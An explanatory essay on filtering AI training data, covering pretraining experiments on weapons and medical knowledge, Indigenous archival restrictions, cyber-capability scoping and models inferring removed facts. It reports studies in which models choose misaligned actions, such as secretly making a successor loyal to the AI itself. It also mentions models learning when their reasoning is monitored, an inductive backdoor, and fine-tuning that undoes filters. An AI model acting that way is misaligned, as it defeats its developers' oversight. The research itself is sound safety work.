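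The researchers then gave each version 4,174 scenarios with a choice of two actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios, and the researchers used the rest to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any later training.

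| What the model read about AI | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Exclusion clearly made a difference. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including a lot of harmless discussion of AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stories about bad behaviour from the effect of text about AI in general. Adding bad examples had little effect, and none in scenarios the documents didn't cover. Adding good examples worked much better than removing material.

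Developers normally follow pretraining with further training to make a model helpful and safe. After this step, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the version trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained each version only once because of the cost.

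The best evidence against a lasting effect comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). OpenAI trained three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One copy was trained on Tice and colleagues' good examples, one on their bad examples and one on neither. All three were then trained to reason through problems. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. When the models carried out tasks as agents, the three did not differ significantly.

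OpenAI tested adding text but not removing it, so its results are only indirect evidence about exclusion. They do suggest that later training can largely override what a model has read about AI. The AI Futures Project's *Against misalignment as self fulfilling* had already argued this. The group had a stake in the question because critics had told it that its published scenario about a misaligned AI might help cause one. It replied that if such text turned out to matter, developers should filter it out of their training data, since nobody could persuade the whole world to stop writing about the subject.

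Tice and colleagues themselves give a good reason not to rely on exclusion. Many of their examples of good behaviour show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, and a model that has never seen such a temptation may be worse at recognising one. They would still consider removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when someone is watching. This harm is more specific than the influence of robot stories, and most users would not notice that the documents were missing.

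### Knowledge that a community restricts

In March 1890 an amateur anthropologist, Jesse Walter Fewkes, recorded Passamaquoddy people in Maine on wax cylinders. The rights to the recordings belonged first to Fewkes and then to Harvard University, not to the people whose songs and stories he recorded. Anderson, Hudson and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* to show why copyright is a poor guide to who should control such material. Collectors often worked without consent, and the expiry of copyright does not mean that anyone has since consented.

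*Protocols for Native American Archival Materials* (First Archivist Circle, 2007) asks libraries and archives to consult the communities concerned about sacred or secret material. Native American and non-Native archivists, librarians and scholars wrote it together, and the Society of American Archivists endorsed it in 2018. One of its examples is a 1991 agreement between the Hopi Tribe and the Cline Library at Northern Arizona University, under which the library would not reproduce sensitive images of ceremonies or put them on the internet without written permission from the tribe's cultural preservation office. Visitors could still see the images at the library.

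The Protocols sometimes go further than closure. They say certain items, such as a photograph of a sacred ceremony, should not be preserved for ever, and they ask archivists not to prolong the life of such material artificially if the community objects. This is a rare case of archival guidance allowing a record to be lost because of what it contains.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) apply similar ideas to data in general. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have the authority to control its use. Those who work with the data should be open about how they use it, and should judge possible harm, including harm from future uses, from the point of view of the people concerned. The Alliance meant these principles to complement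 the rules of the open-data movement, which encourage sharing but barely cover history or unequal power.

One practical tool is a label that stays with a digital item and states the community's conditions, such as "community use only". Anderson and colleagues wrote their guidance for Creative Commons and Local Contexts, the non-profit behind these labels. In it, even Creative Commons, which exists to promote sharing, accepts that there can be legitimate reasons not to share heritage openly. But a label, like a canary string, works only if developers respect it. UBC CTLT Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025), from the University of British Columbia, points out that a great deal of material taken without consent is now online, where bots collecting data for AI are likely to scrape it.

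Many librarians will object that restricting knowledge to a group conflicts with intellectual freedom. The Protocols reply that archives already close records for privacy and security, and that groups, like individuals, can have a claim to confidentiality. This argument is persuasive for a secret ceremony, but less so for a community's ordinary history, which outsiders may have good reasons to study. It can also be hard to tell who speaks for a community, and the Protocols ask tribes to make that information public. Excluding everything written in or about an Indigenous language would be a crude response and could harm the people it was meant to protect.

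This ground applies because the decision about the material belongs to someone else, whether or not outsiders could do something dangerous with it. The Protocols allow a library to go ahead if a community does not answer a good-faith request for consultation, but a developer that scrapes the web has usually not made such a request.

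## How is a subject filtered out of training data, and what does that change?

A developer that wants to keep a subject out of a model has to find the relevant text among hundreds of millions of documents, remove it, and train the model on what is left. Three groups of researchers have described doing this in detail, and in each case the model became worse at the unwanted subject and stayed about as good at most others. But one filter removed only about a third of the knowledge that a test could detect, while others left models scoring at about the level of guessing.

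### From a definition to a trained model

The developer first defines a forget domain (the subject the model should be poor at) and a retain domain (the subjects it should stay good at). The boundary is hard to draw. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations, so a list of keywords cannot separate them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of the subject from the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to weapons without being dangerous themselves. WMDP's makers had also collected 24,453 papers on the biology behind the questions and 66,360 papers on biology in general.

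Next, people or language models label examples of both domains, and the developer trains a classifier on them. The examples need to resemble the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues started with scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear on the web in lectures, news articles or exam questions. So they had one language model rewrite papers in those forms and another label about 75,000 web documents.

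The developer then has to choose the classifier's threshold. Lowering it raises recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, but usually reduces precision, the share of discarded documents that were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, so their classifier discarded a document if it estimated at least a 1.05% chance that the document was on the unwanted subject.

Finally, the developer trains a model from scratch on the remaining text and tests it on both domains. For comparison, researchers usually train a second model on the same amount of text from the unfiltered corpus. Unlike an archivist, who can look at the shelves to see what an appraisal decision removed, a developer has to train a model to see what filtering removed. Because training is expensive, most published experiments use models far smaller than the leading ones.

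### How much to remove at once

Archivists can close or discard a whole series of records, a single file or a single item. In sensitivity review, which takes place before records are released, they can also black out part of a page and release the rest. Developers can filter training data at similar levels.

| Archivist's level | Developer's level | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series, such as all of a clinic's case files | Source, such as a journal or database | One decision covers everything in it | Loses much harmless material, and misses the subject elsewhere |
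| File | Website | Cheap and easy to explain | Many sites mix harmless and hazardous pages |
| Item, such as a letter | Document | Finds the subject wherever it appears | Loses a whole document because of one paragraph |
| Blacked-out passage | Token | Keeps the rest of the document | Needs much more detailed labels |

Developers of biological models have filtered at the highest level. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the preferred safeguard for such models, but also examines how easily fine-tuning can restore what they lack.

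OpenAI uses a US government list of markets notorious for piracy as one signal when deciding which websites to exclude entirely, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It may also use keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching to remove illegal content. Hash-matching recognises copies of items that someone has already identified.

A document can be harmless as a whole and still teach a model something unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents but which picked up some basic French from the phrases and sentences some of them quoted. To keep French out by removing documents, OpenAI would have had to discard a lot of good English.

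Archivists often work at the level of the series because reading every item takes too long. Boles and Young's students had to go through the medical school's correspondence almost letter by letter. Reading time matters much less to a developer, because a small program can score every word in a corpus using a small fraction of the compute needed to train the model. Filtering is limited instead by how accurately the program can distinguish one kind of text from another.

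These tools work on any subject that someone can describe. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that keyword rules and site blocking can remove a particular historical event, and that classifiers can remove a viewpoint.

### A billion documents

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. A classifier that catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would miss 5,000 hazardous documents and remove about 10 million harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the removed documents would be hazardous (95,000 out of about 10.1 million), because harmless documents are so much more common.

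The developer could send everything that the classifier flags to a second one, and remove only what both flag. The second classifier would have to read only about 1% of the corpus, so it could be much slower and use more compute per document. If it had the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, the number of harmless documents lost would fall to about 100,000. But it would let through 5% of the hazardous documents that the first had caught. A developer more worried about missing hazardous documents could instead remove anything that either classifier flags.

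| Filter | Hazardous documents left in | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 5,000 | 10 million |
| Two classifiers, both must flag | 9,750 | 100,000 |
| Two classifiers, either may flag | 250 | 20 million |

Real classifiers would do worse than this, because the second will often wrongly flag the same virology lecture as the first. For example, if the second classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless documents it received, the corpus would lose a million harmless documents.

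Losing 1% of a corpus could remove much of its material on subjects close to the filtered one, such as microbiology and infection control, because the losses are more likely to come from those subjects than to be random. Random losses of that size might hardly affect a model. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of training-data filters, gives examples of both kinds of error. The filters let through an advertisement for cannabis sweets. They also removed practical advice on a health condition, and a reviewer objected that people with the condition would lose useful information.

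### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared six ways to find the text about weapons they wanted to remove. The method that needed the least computation measured how densely a document used names from a list of items that called for caution. Another used pairs of neighbouring words. A more elaborate method compared how well an ordinary language model and one specialised in harmful text could predict a document. If the specialised model did much better, the document probably contained similar material.

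The two classifiers that did best in testing used a language model to judge the text. One used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed a written description of harmful content. The other used a much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on labelled examples.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had Claude write some. For harmless documents it answered ordinary science questions, and for harmful ones it answered questions from WMDP. They then calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) into a number between 0 and 1:

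F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues tried using the small model first and Sonnet second. To their surprise, this two-step filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions compared with no filtering. Adding the list of names to the small model, so that either could flag a document, made no consistent difference. In the end they used the small model alone.

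They suspected real documents were too different from the ones Claude had written. They also thought harm might be too subtle to specify in a prompt, and that a classifier could learn it better from examples. Whatever the reason, a classifier's test score was a poor predictor of how well it would work as a filter.

F1 scores can also mislead because test sets usually contain a much larger share of hazardous documents than a real corpus does. The single classifier in the billion-document example would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set in which half the documents were hazardous, but 0.02 on the billion documents.

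Setting the filter's threshold at 0.939 removed about a third of the detectable weapons knowledge without significant loss elsewhere, though the results for mathematics were noisy. Lowering the threshold could remove more, but knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology was the first to decline when the filter removed too much.

### A word list for biology

O'Brien and colleagues relied more on keywords. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the WMDP papers and check that each was relevant to biological risk. They then dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two of these terms. The more lenient filter sent those documents to a classifier, which could approve them.

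In tests, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44–58% of what it flagged was relevant, depending on the test set. That share was probably lower in the actual corpus, where the list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million of 410 million. When the researchers added the classifier with its threshold at 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The classifier therefore rated nearly nine in ten of the flagged documents as more likely harmless than not.

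Filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model, even with both stages applied throughout, and took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens came from a separate, higher-quality collection with more scientific text. Filtering with the word list removed 9.36% of the documents in that collection.

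O'Brien and colleagues also found that the WMDP questions were easier than they looked. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models all answered them correctly from the options alone. They also tried a version, where guessing would still score 25%, in which the model saw each option separately and the one it rated most probable counted as its choice.

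| Filter in main stage / final stage | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options not shown | MMLU, a test of 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list / word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list / word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Word list and classifier / word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Filtering clearly reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted biology. The filtered models' average scores on four general tests ranged from half a point below the unfiltered model's to nearly two points above it.

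O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods developers apply after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, but this fine-tuning did not help the filtered models learn the missing material at all.

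The researchers acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone able to do that could probably run it for longer. They thought good training material would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. That is a reasonable point about amateurs, but a weaker one about a well-funded group with its own experts.

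The filtered models could still use information that someone gave them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the abstract with the question, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to read a scientific text and answer questions about it. A filtered model with web access could therefore look up what it had not learned, although its user could do the same search.

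Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts. But combining fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every defence the researchers tested.

They also tried to replace true biology with false biology by adding documents that a language model had rewritten to contain errors. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspected that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

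### Removing single tokens

Rathi and Radford tested whether a developer could do less damage by removing tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject.

They first labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity inside a language model into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. They identified 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one, to cover "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

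The labeling method was too slow to run on a whole corpus, so a much smaller classifier was trained on its labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

The researchers tried two ways of filtering out the flagged medical tokens. In one, the model still read the tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, like the black ink on a released record.

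When the researchers replaced medical tokens with placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. In separate experiments with smaller models, token filtering harmed biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

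On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to guessing. Their answers to ordinary health questions were often nonsense; one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers and rated those from the token-filtered models at most a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's.

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions while answering others normally. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and did not refuse other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

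The researchers think the token-filtered model had an easy task because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. So a developer could probably train such a model to refuse the whole subject, but would find it harder to train it to answer questions about one part and refuse questions about another.

When the researchers deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, but this also makes the model worse at everything else. Larger models cope better because they can learn the harmless subjects from fewer examples. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might eventually learn a dangerous subject the same way, from the few examples that get through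 the filter.

### Why the results differ so much

The choice of test explains much of the difference. On O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, filtering removed 42–50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, not much more than the third that Chen and colleagues reported. On tests where the same models could not compare the options, filtering removed between 84% and all of the advantage. A model that knows little about a subject can still rule out an answer that looks wrong beside the others, so multiple-choice scores may understate how much a filter has removed.

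The 7,000-fold slowdown looks far larger than either result, but it measures computation, and models improve slowly as developers add more of it. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation reduces a model's prediction error by 10%. The error would then be about 50% higher with a 7,000-fold slowdown and about 17% higher with a 30-fold slowdown, and both differences are still substantial.

Scale matters too. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied it with models trained on chess games. They let the models learn from only some of the moves that players made when in check, and then measured how well the models replied to check. In their formula, *f* is the fraction of those moves that a model learned from. The other quantity, τ, is how much the rest of the training contributes to the skill, compared with what the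 moves themselves add. Leaving out moves multiplies the odds that the model will prefer a legal reply by:

(*f* + τ) / (1 + τ)

As the models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015. If a filter leaves 5% of the relevant examples, as in the billion-document case, the odds fall to 17% of the fully trained model's at the earlier stage and to 6% at the later one. The filter removes the same share of relevant examples in both cases, but as the unfiltered model improves, it gains more from the examples that the filtered model lacks. This fits Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering had more effect on larger models.

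The formula worked without adjustment for chess and for questions about capital cities, but Marosi and Antal had to adjust it for other skills, so the exact percentages may not carry over to biology. They also found that improved models needed less of the missing material to catch up. A filter can therefore leave a wider gap in a larger model and still be easier to undo.

Studies disagree most strikingly about how much fine-tuning a filter can withstand. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical filtering to compare it with its own method. By its measure, fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers undid the filter in a document-filtered model with about a billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues' filter had held up against 305 million tokens.

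The difference is probably largely due to what each team counted as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one. A model can make quick progress on that by learning the papers' vocabulary and style. To answer O'Brien and colleagues' questions, it has to learn particular facts. The two teams also filtered different subjects and used models of very different sizes, so neither figure shows how long a filter would last in general.

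Glarou and Jaggi also found a smaller advantage for token filtering than Rathi and Radford did. At about a billion weights, undoing token filtering took 2.2 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering. Rathi and Radford's figures for their 1.8-billion-weight model imply a ratio of nearly nine. Token filtering was harder to undo in both studies, but how much harder is unclear.

The effect of filtering may also depend on what a developer wants to remove. Other researchers have found that models trained on less toxic text are sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusiveness, which require no special knowledge. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Tice and colleagues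 changed how often a model chose misaligned actions by removing most discussion of AI from its training text.

### What developers say they filter

Companies disclose much less about the models they sell. One of the clearest statements is in OpenAI's documentation for the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it had filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

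OpenAI's later documents are vaguer. The GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's training and safety, mentions "rigorous filtering" to maintain quality and reduce risks. The account of training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which names only personal information. Elsewhere, the card says OpenAI improved the model's alignment partly through the composition of its pretraining data, but it does not explain how. The public summary of Astra's training content says OpenAI filtered the data for quality and safety, but it also names no dangerous subject. OpenAI may still be filtering out text on weapons, but these documents do not establish that it is.

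In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says its filtering methods included "deduplication and classification". It does not say what the classifiers were meant to detect. Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that Anthropic can filter out text about weapons, but not that it did so for these models.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that the developers of Beam, a language model, removed sexual content and sensitive personal details from its training data. They say that future filtering will include detection of "individual harms", which suggests that they have not yet filtered for particular dangerous subjects in this way.

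O'Brien and colleagues looked at several developers' statements in 2025 and found no precise details of what the developers had removed, how and how much they had removed, or how they had checked the results. The newer documents from OpenAI and Anthropic lack these details too. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and worries about copyright.

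Bostrom's attention hazard is a better reason not to publish a detailed list of removed topics. A developer could still report what share of its corpus it removed and how the model scored on tests of the forget and retain domains.

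## Does leaving out the training leave out the ability?

Researchers have mostly checked the effects of filtering training text by asking models questions. But answering questions about a subject is different from carrying out a task in it. A person can know every rule of the road and still be unable to park. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle called these two kinds of knowledge "knowing that" and "knowing how", and a developer who worries about what a model might do has to consider both.

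A language model gains some factual knowledge and some know-how in pretraining, since the corpus contains encyclopaedias as well as manuals. Developers then teach a lot of know-how through reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program. Another program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A developer can therefore leave the corpus unchanged and choose which tasks the model practises.

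This is a form of capability scoping, or deciding which kinds of task a model should be able to do and for whom. It suits computer security better than filtering does, because programmers need most of the facts that intruders need. It also resembles macroappraisal, in which archivists consider functions before files, because the developer considers tasks before documents.

An archivist who ranks a function as unimportant ends up with few of its records. But a model may still be able to do a task that its developer left out of training, because other tasks trained it in the same component skills.

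### Anthropic's decisions about cyber training

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. On 16 April it released a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. According to Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, the company had tried during training to make Opus 4.7 worse at cyber tasks while leaving its other abilities intact. Bathgate could not remember another developer deliberately weakening one of its leading models. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos at cyber tasks, but Mythos was more powerful overall, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attempt worked.

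Anthropic described a simpler policy for its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had intentionally avoided training both models on cyber tasks. That statement covers what the models practised, and doesn't mean that Anthropic removed writing about computer security from the corpus.

To break into a system through a software flaw, an intruder first finds the flaw, a mistake that makes a program misbehave. They then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the computer do something its owner did not intend. Many flaws only make a program crash, and turning a crash into control of the machine can be much harder than finding the flaw. Exploitation is the more dangerous half of the skill, because a program's owner also looks for flaws in order to repair them.

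Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) reports tests of both halves with the safeguards switched off. One test, OSS-Fuzz, used about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model had to find a flaw in an up-to-date program without hints, then exploit it as far as it could. A crash earned 0.2, and full control over what the program did next earned 1.0.

Two other tests focused on exploitation. In one, the model received crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox, and made 250 attempts to turn them into working exploits. In the other, ExploitBench, it received 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. CyScenarioBench tested whether a model could plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The comparison model, Mythos 5, was the version of Anthropic's leading model that only trusted partners could use.

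| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic also gave an early version of Opus 5 to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute ran it on three "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long series of steps to reach a goal. On the range that simulated a company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, comparable to the results of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

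On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. It did not complete the third range, an industrial control system, which only Mythos Preview had finished. The institute concluded that the three models were about equally able to attack small, weakly secured company networks once inside.

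### Did the omission work?

One reading is that scoping succeeded where it mattered most, in limiting the model's ability to exploit flaws. Programmers look for bugs all the time but seldom build exploits, so a model that practises programming will learn to find flaws, whether or not anyone intends it, but will get little practice at exploiting them. If Anthropic left out only the security exercises, Opus 5 should have nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws and lagged behind it at exploiting them, as the OSS-Fuzz results show. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reported that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. *Claude Opus 5*, by the commentator thezvi, also attributes the gap partly to the avoided training.

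The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the counts are small. If both models had been equally likely to produce each of the 17 exploits, a split at least as uneven as four to 13 would occur by chance about one time in 20. The gap also depends on the test. Opus 5 produced 31% as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, but 59% as many on the Firefox test and 75% as many on ExploitBench. Mythos 5 was also the most capable model that Anthropic had trained at the time, so it might have been better at exploitation even if neither model had been trained to do it.

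The other reading is that improvements in general ability undo the restriction. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are the better comparison here, because Anthropic avoided cyber training for both. Opus 5 came out eight weeks after Opus 4.8 and produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for the earlier model. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the model becoming more capable in general. The smaller Sonnet 5 also had no targeted cyber training and produced no complete exploits, which fits the same pattern.

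The institute's results also support this reading. Its simulated networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, as real ones often do. An intruder can probably get a long way through such a network without inventing difficult exploits, so the simulations would not reveal a weakness at inventing them. That weakness would also do little to protect a hospital with an old, badly configured network. But the simulations had no defenders responding to the attack, so they don't show how Opus 5 would do against a well-run security team.

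Both readings could be partly right. There is good evidence that general progress made Opus 5 much more dangerous than its predecessor. It is also plausible that leaving out the practice made Opus 5 less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to establish this.

To measure the effect properly, a developer would give two copies of the same pretrained model equal amounts of further training, with cyber tasks included for one copy and replaced by other programming tasks for the other. Testers would then switch off the safeguards and measure separately how well each copy finds vulnerabilities and how well it exploits them, with equal time limits. The developer would have to train each version several times, because results vary by luck from run to run, and repeat the experiment at several model sizes to see whether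 the gap between the copies closes. A third copy trained without any debugging practice would show how much programming ability the model would have to lose to remove the rest of the cyber skill.

Even that experiment's result could be misleading. In Marosi and Antal's work on chess, specific practice made proportionally more difference as models improved. If the same holds for exploitation, unpractised models could fall further behind otherwise identical practised ones while still becoming more dangerous every few months. A developer who reported only the gap between them would make the policy look more protective than it is, because the danger to potential victims depends on what the unpractised model can do.

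### What changed with Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model equalled or beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. Three weeks earlier, the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had described it as Anthropic's most capable model.

This does not prove that general ability closed the gap, because Anthropic may also have changed its training. Anthropic stated in the summary of cyber results for Opus 5 that it had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks. The summary for Opus 5.5 contains no such statement, and neither does the company's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) where it describes the model's training.

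Anthropic did announce that it was keeping the rules it had used for Opus 5 on which cyber requests to block, and that it had temporarily set the filters more cautiously while it worked on reducing false alarms. The following week it released a cheaper model, Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) put that model's cyber ability at about the level of Opus 5's, so it was the first Sonnet to launch with safeguards of this kind. By October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models blocked most cyber work. Whatever Anthropic now does in training, it relies heavily on controlling access to an ability the models already have.

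### Working out what nobody wrote down

Skills can carry over from one task to another, and facts can also come back after a developer has removed them. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this early on in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements giving the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, which they called City 50337 and never identified. Afterwards the models could often say that the city was Paris, and could answer questions about its country or food.

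The distances are enough to identify the city. Paris is about 5,800 kilometres from New York, so it lies on a circle of that radius around New York. It is also about 9,700 kilometres from Tokyo, which gives a second circle that crosses the first at only two points. A third distance, such as 6,500 kilometres from Nairobi, identifies the right one. The models connected the code name with Paris without writing out any such calculation. Training had adjusted their weights to predict the distances, and making that connection was evidently a good way to do so.

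In other experiments, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the results of individual coin tosses, and the models could state whether a coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could sometimes write down the mathematical function that connected them. The ability was unreliable, especially in the smaller model and for more complicated patterns. The researchers still saw a problem for filtering, since a developer who removes every explicit statement of a dangerous fact may leave enough hints for a model to infer it.

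In a later paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as the name of a person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born. When the models had to name the spouse's birthplace immediately, they did no better than chance. They usually succeeded when they could write out the intermediate step. Leading models now routinely reason at length before they answer, so the failure on immediate answers is less reassuring than it first seems.

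In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. No single detail identified Hitler, but the model began to answer as him and gave harmful answers on subjects the details didn't cover. Examining the details one at a time would have revealed no reason to filter any of them out.

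In both this experiment and the one with the unnamed city, the model relied on something it already knew. GPT-4 had learned about Paris in pretraining, so it only had to match a new label to a familiar place. If a developer filters most of virology out of the training data, the model has fewer familiar ideas to match the hints to. These results therefore count strongly against deleting a few names or key sentences, and more weakly against removing a whole subject.

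But someone with enough general training can sometimes work out a subject they were never taught. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

### The mosaic problem

Archivists and government reviewers have long known that documents that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. They call this the mosaic problem. It is hard to deal with in sensitivity review because a reviewer usually reads one file at a time, and the other document needed to reveal the secret may be in another archive or may not be released for another ten years.

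In a well-known example from the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency gave researchers records of state employees' hospital visits, with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and compared it with the hospital records. The list contained no health information, but it showed that only six people in Cambridge shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three were men, and only one of those lived in Weld's ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out the governor's medical record.

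The best-known legal dispute over assembled information began in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had read public sources, toured weapons plants, interviewed scientists and officials, and worked out the rest.

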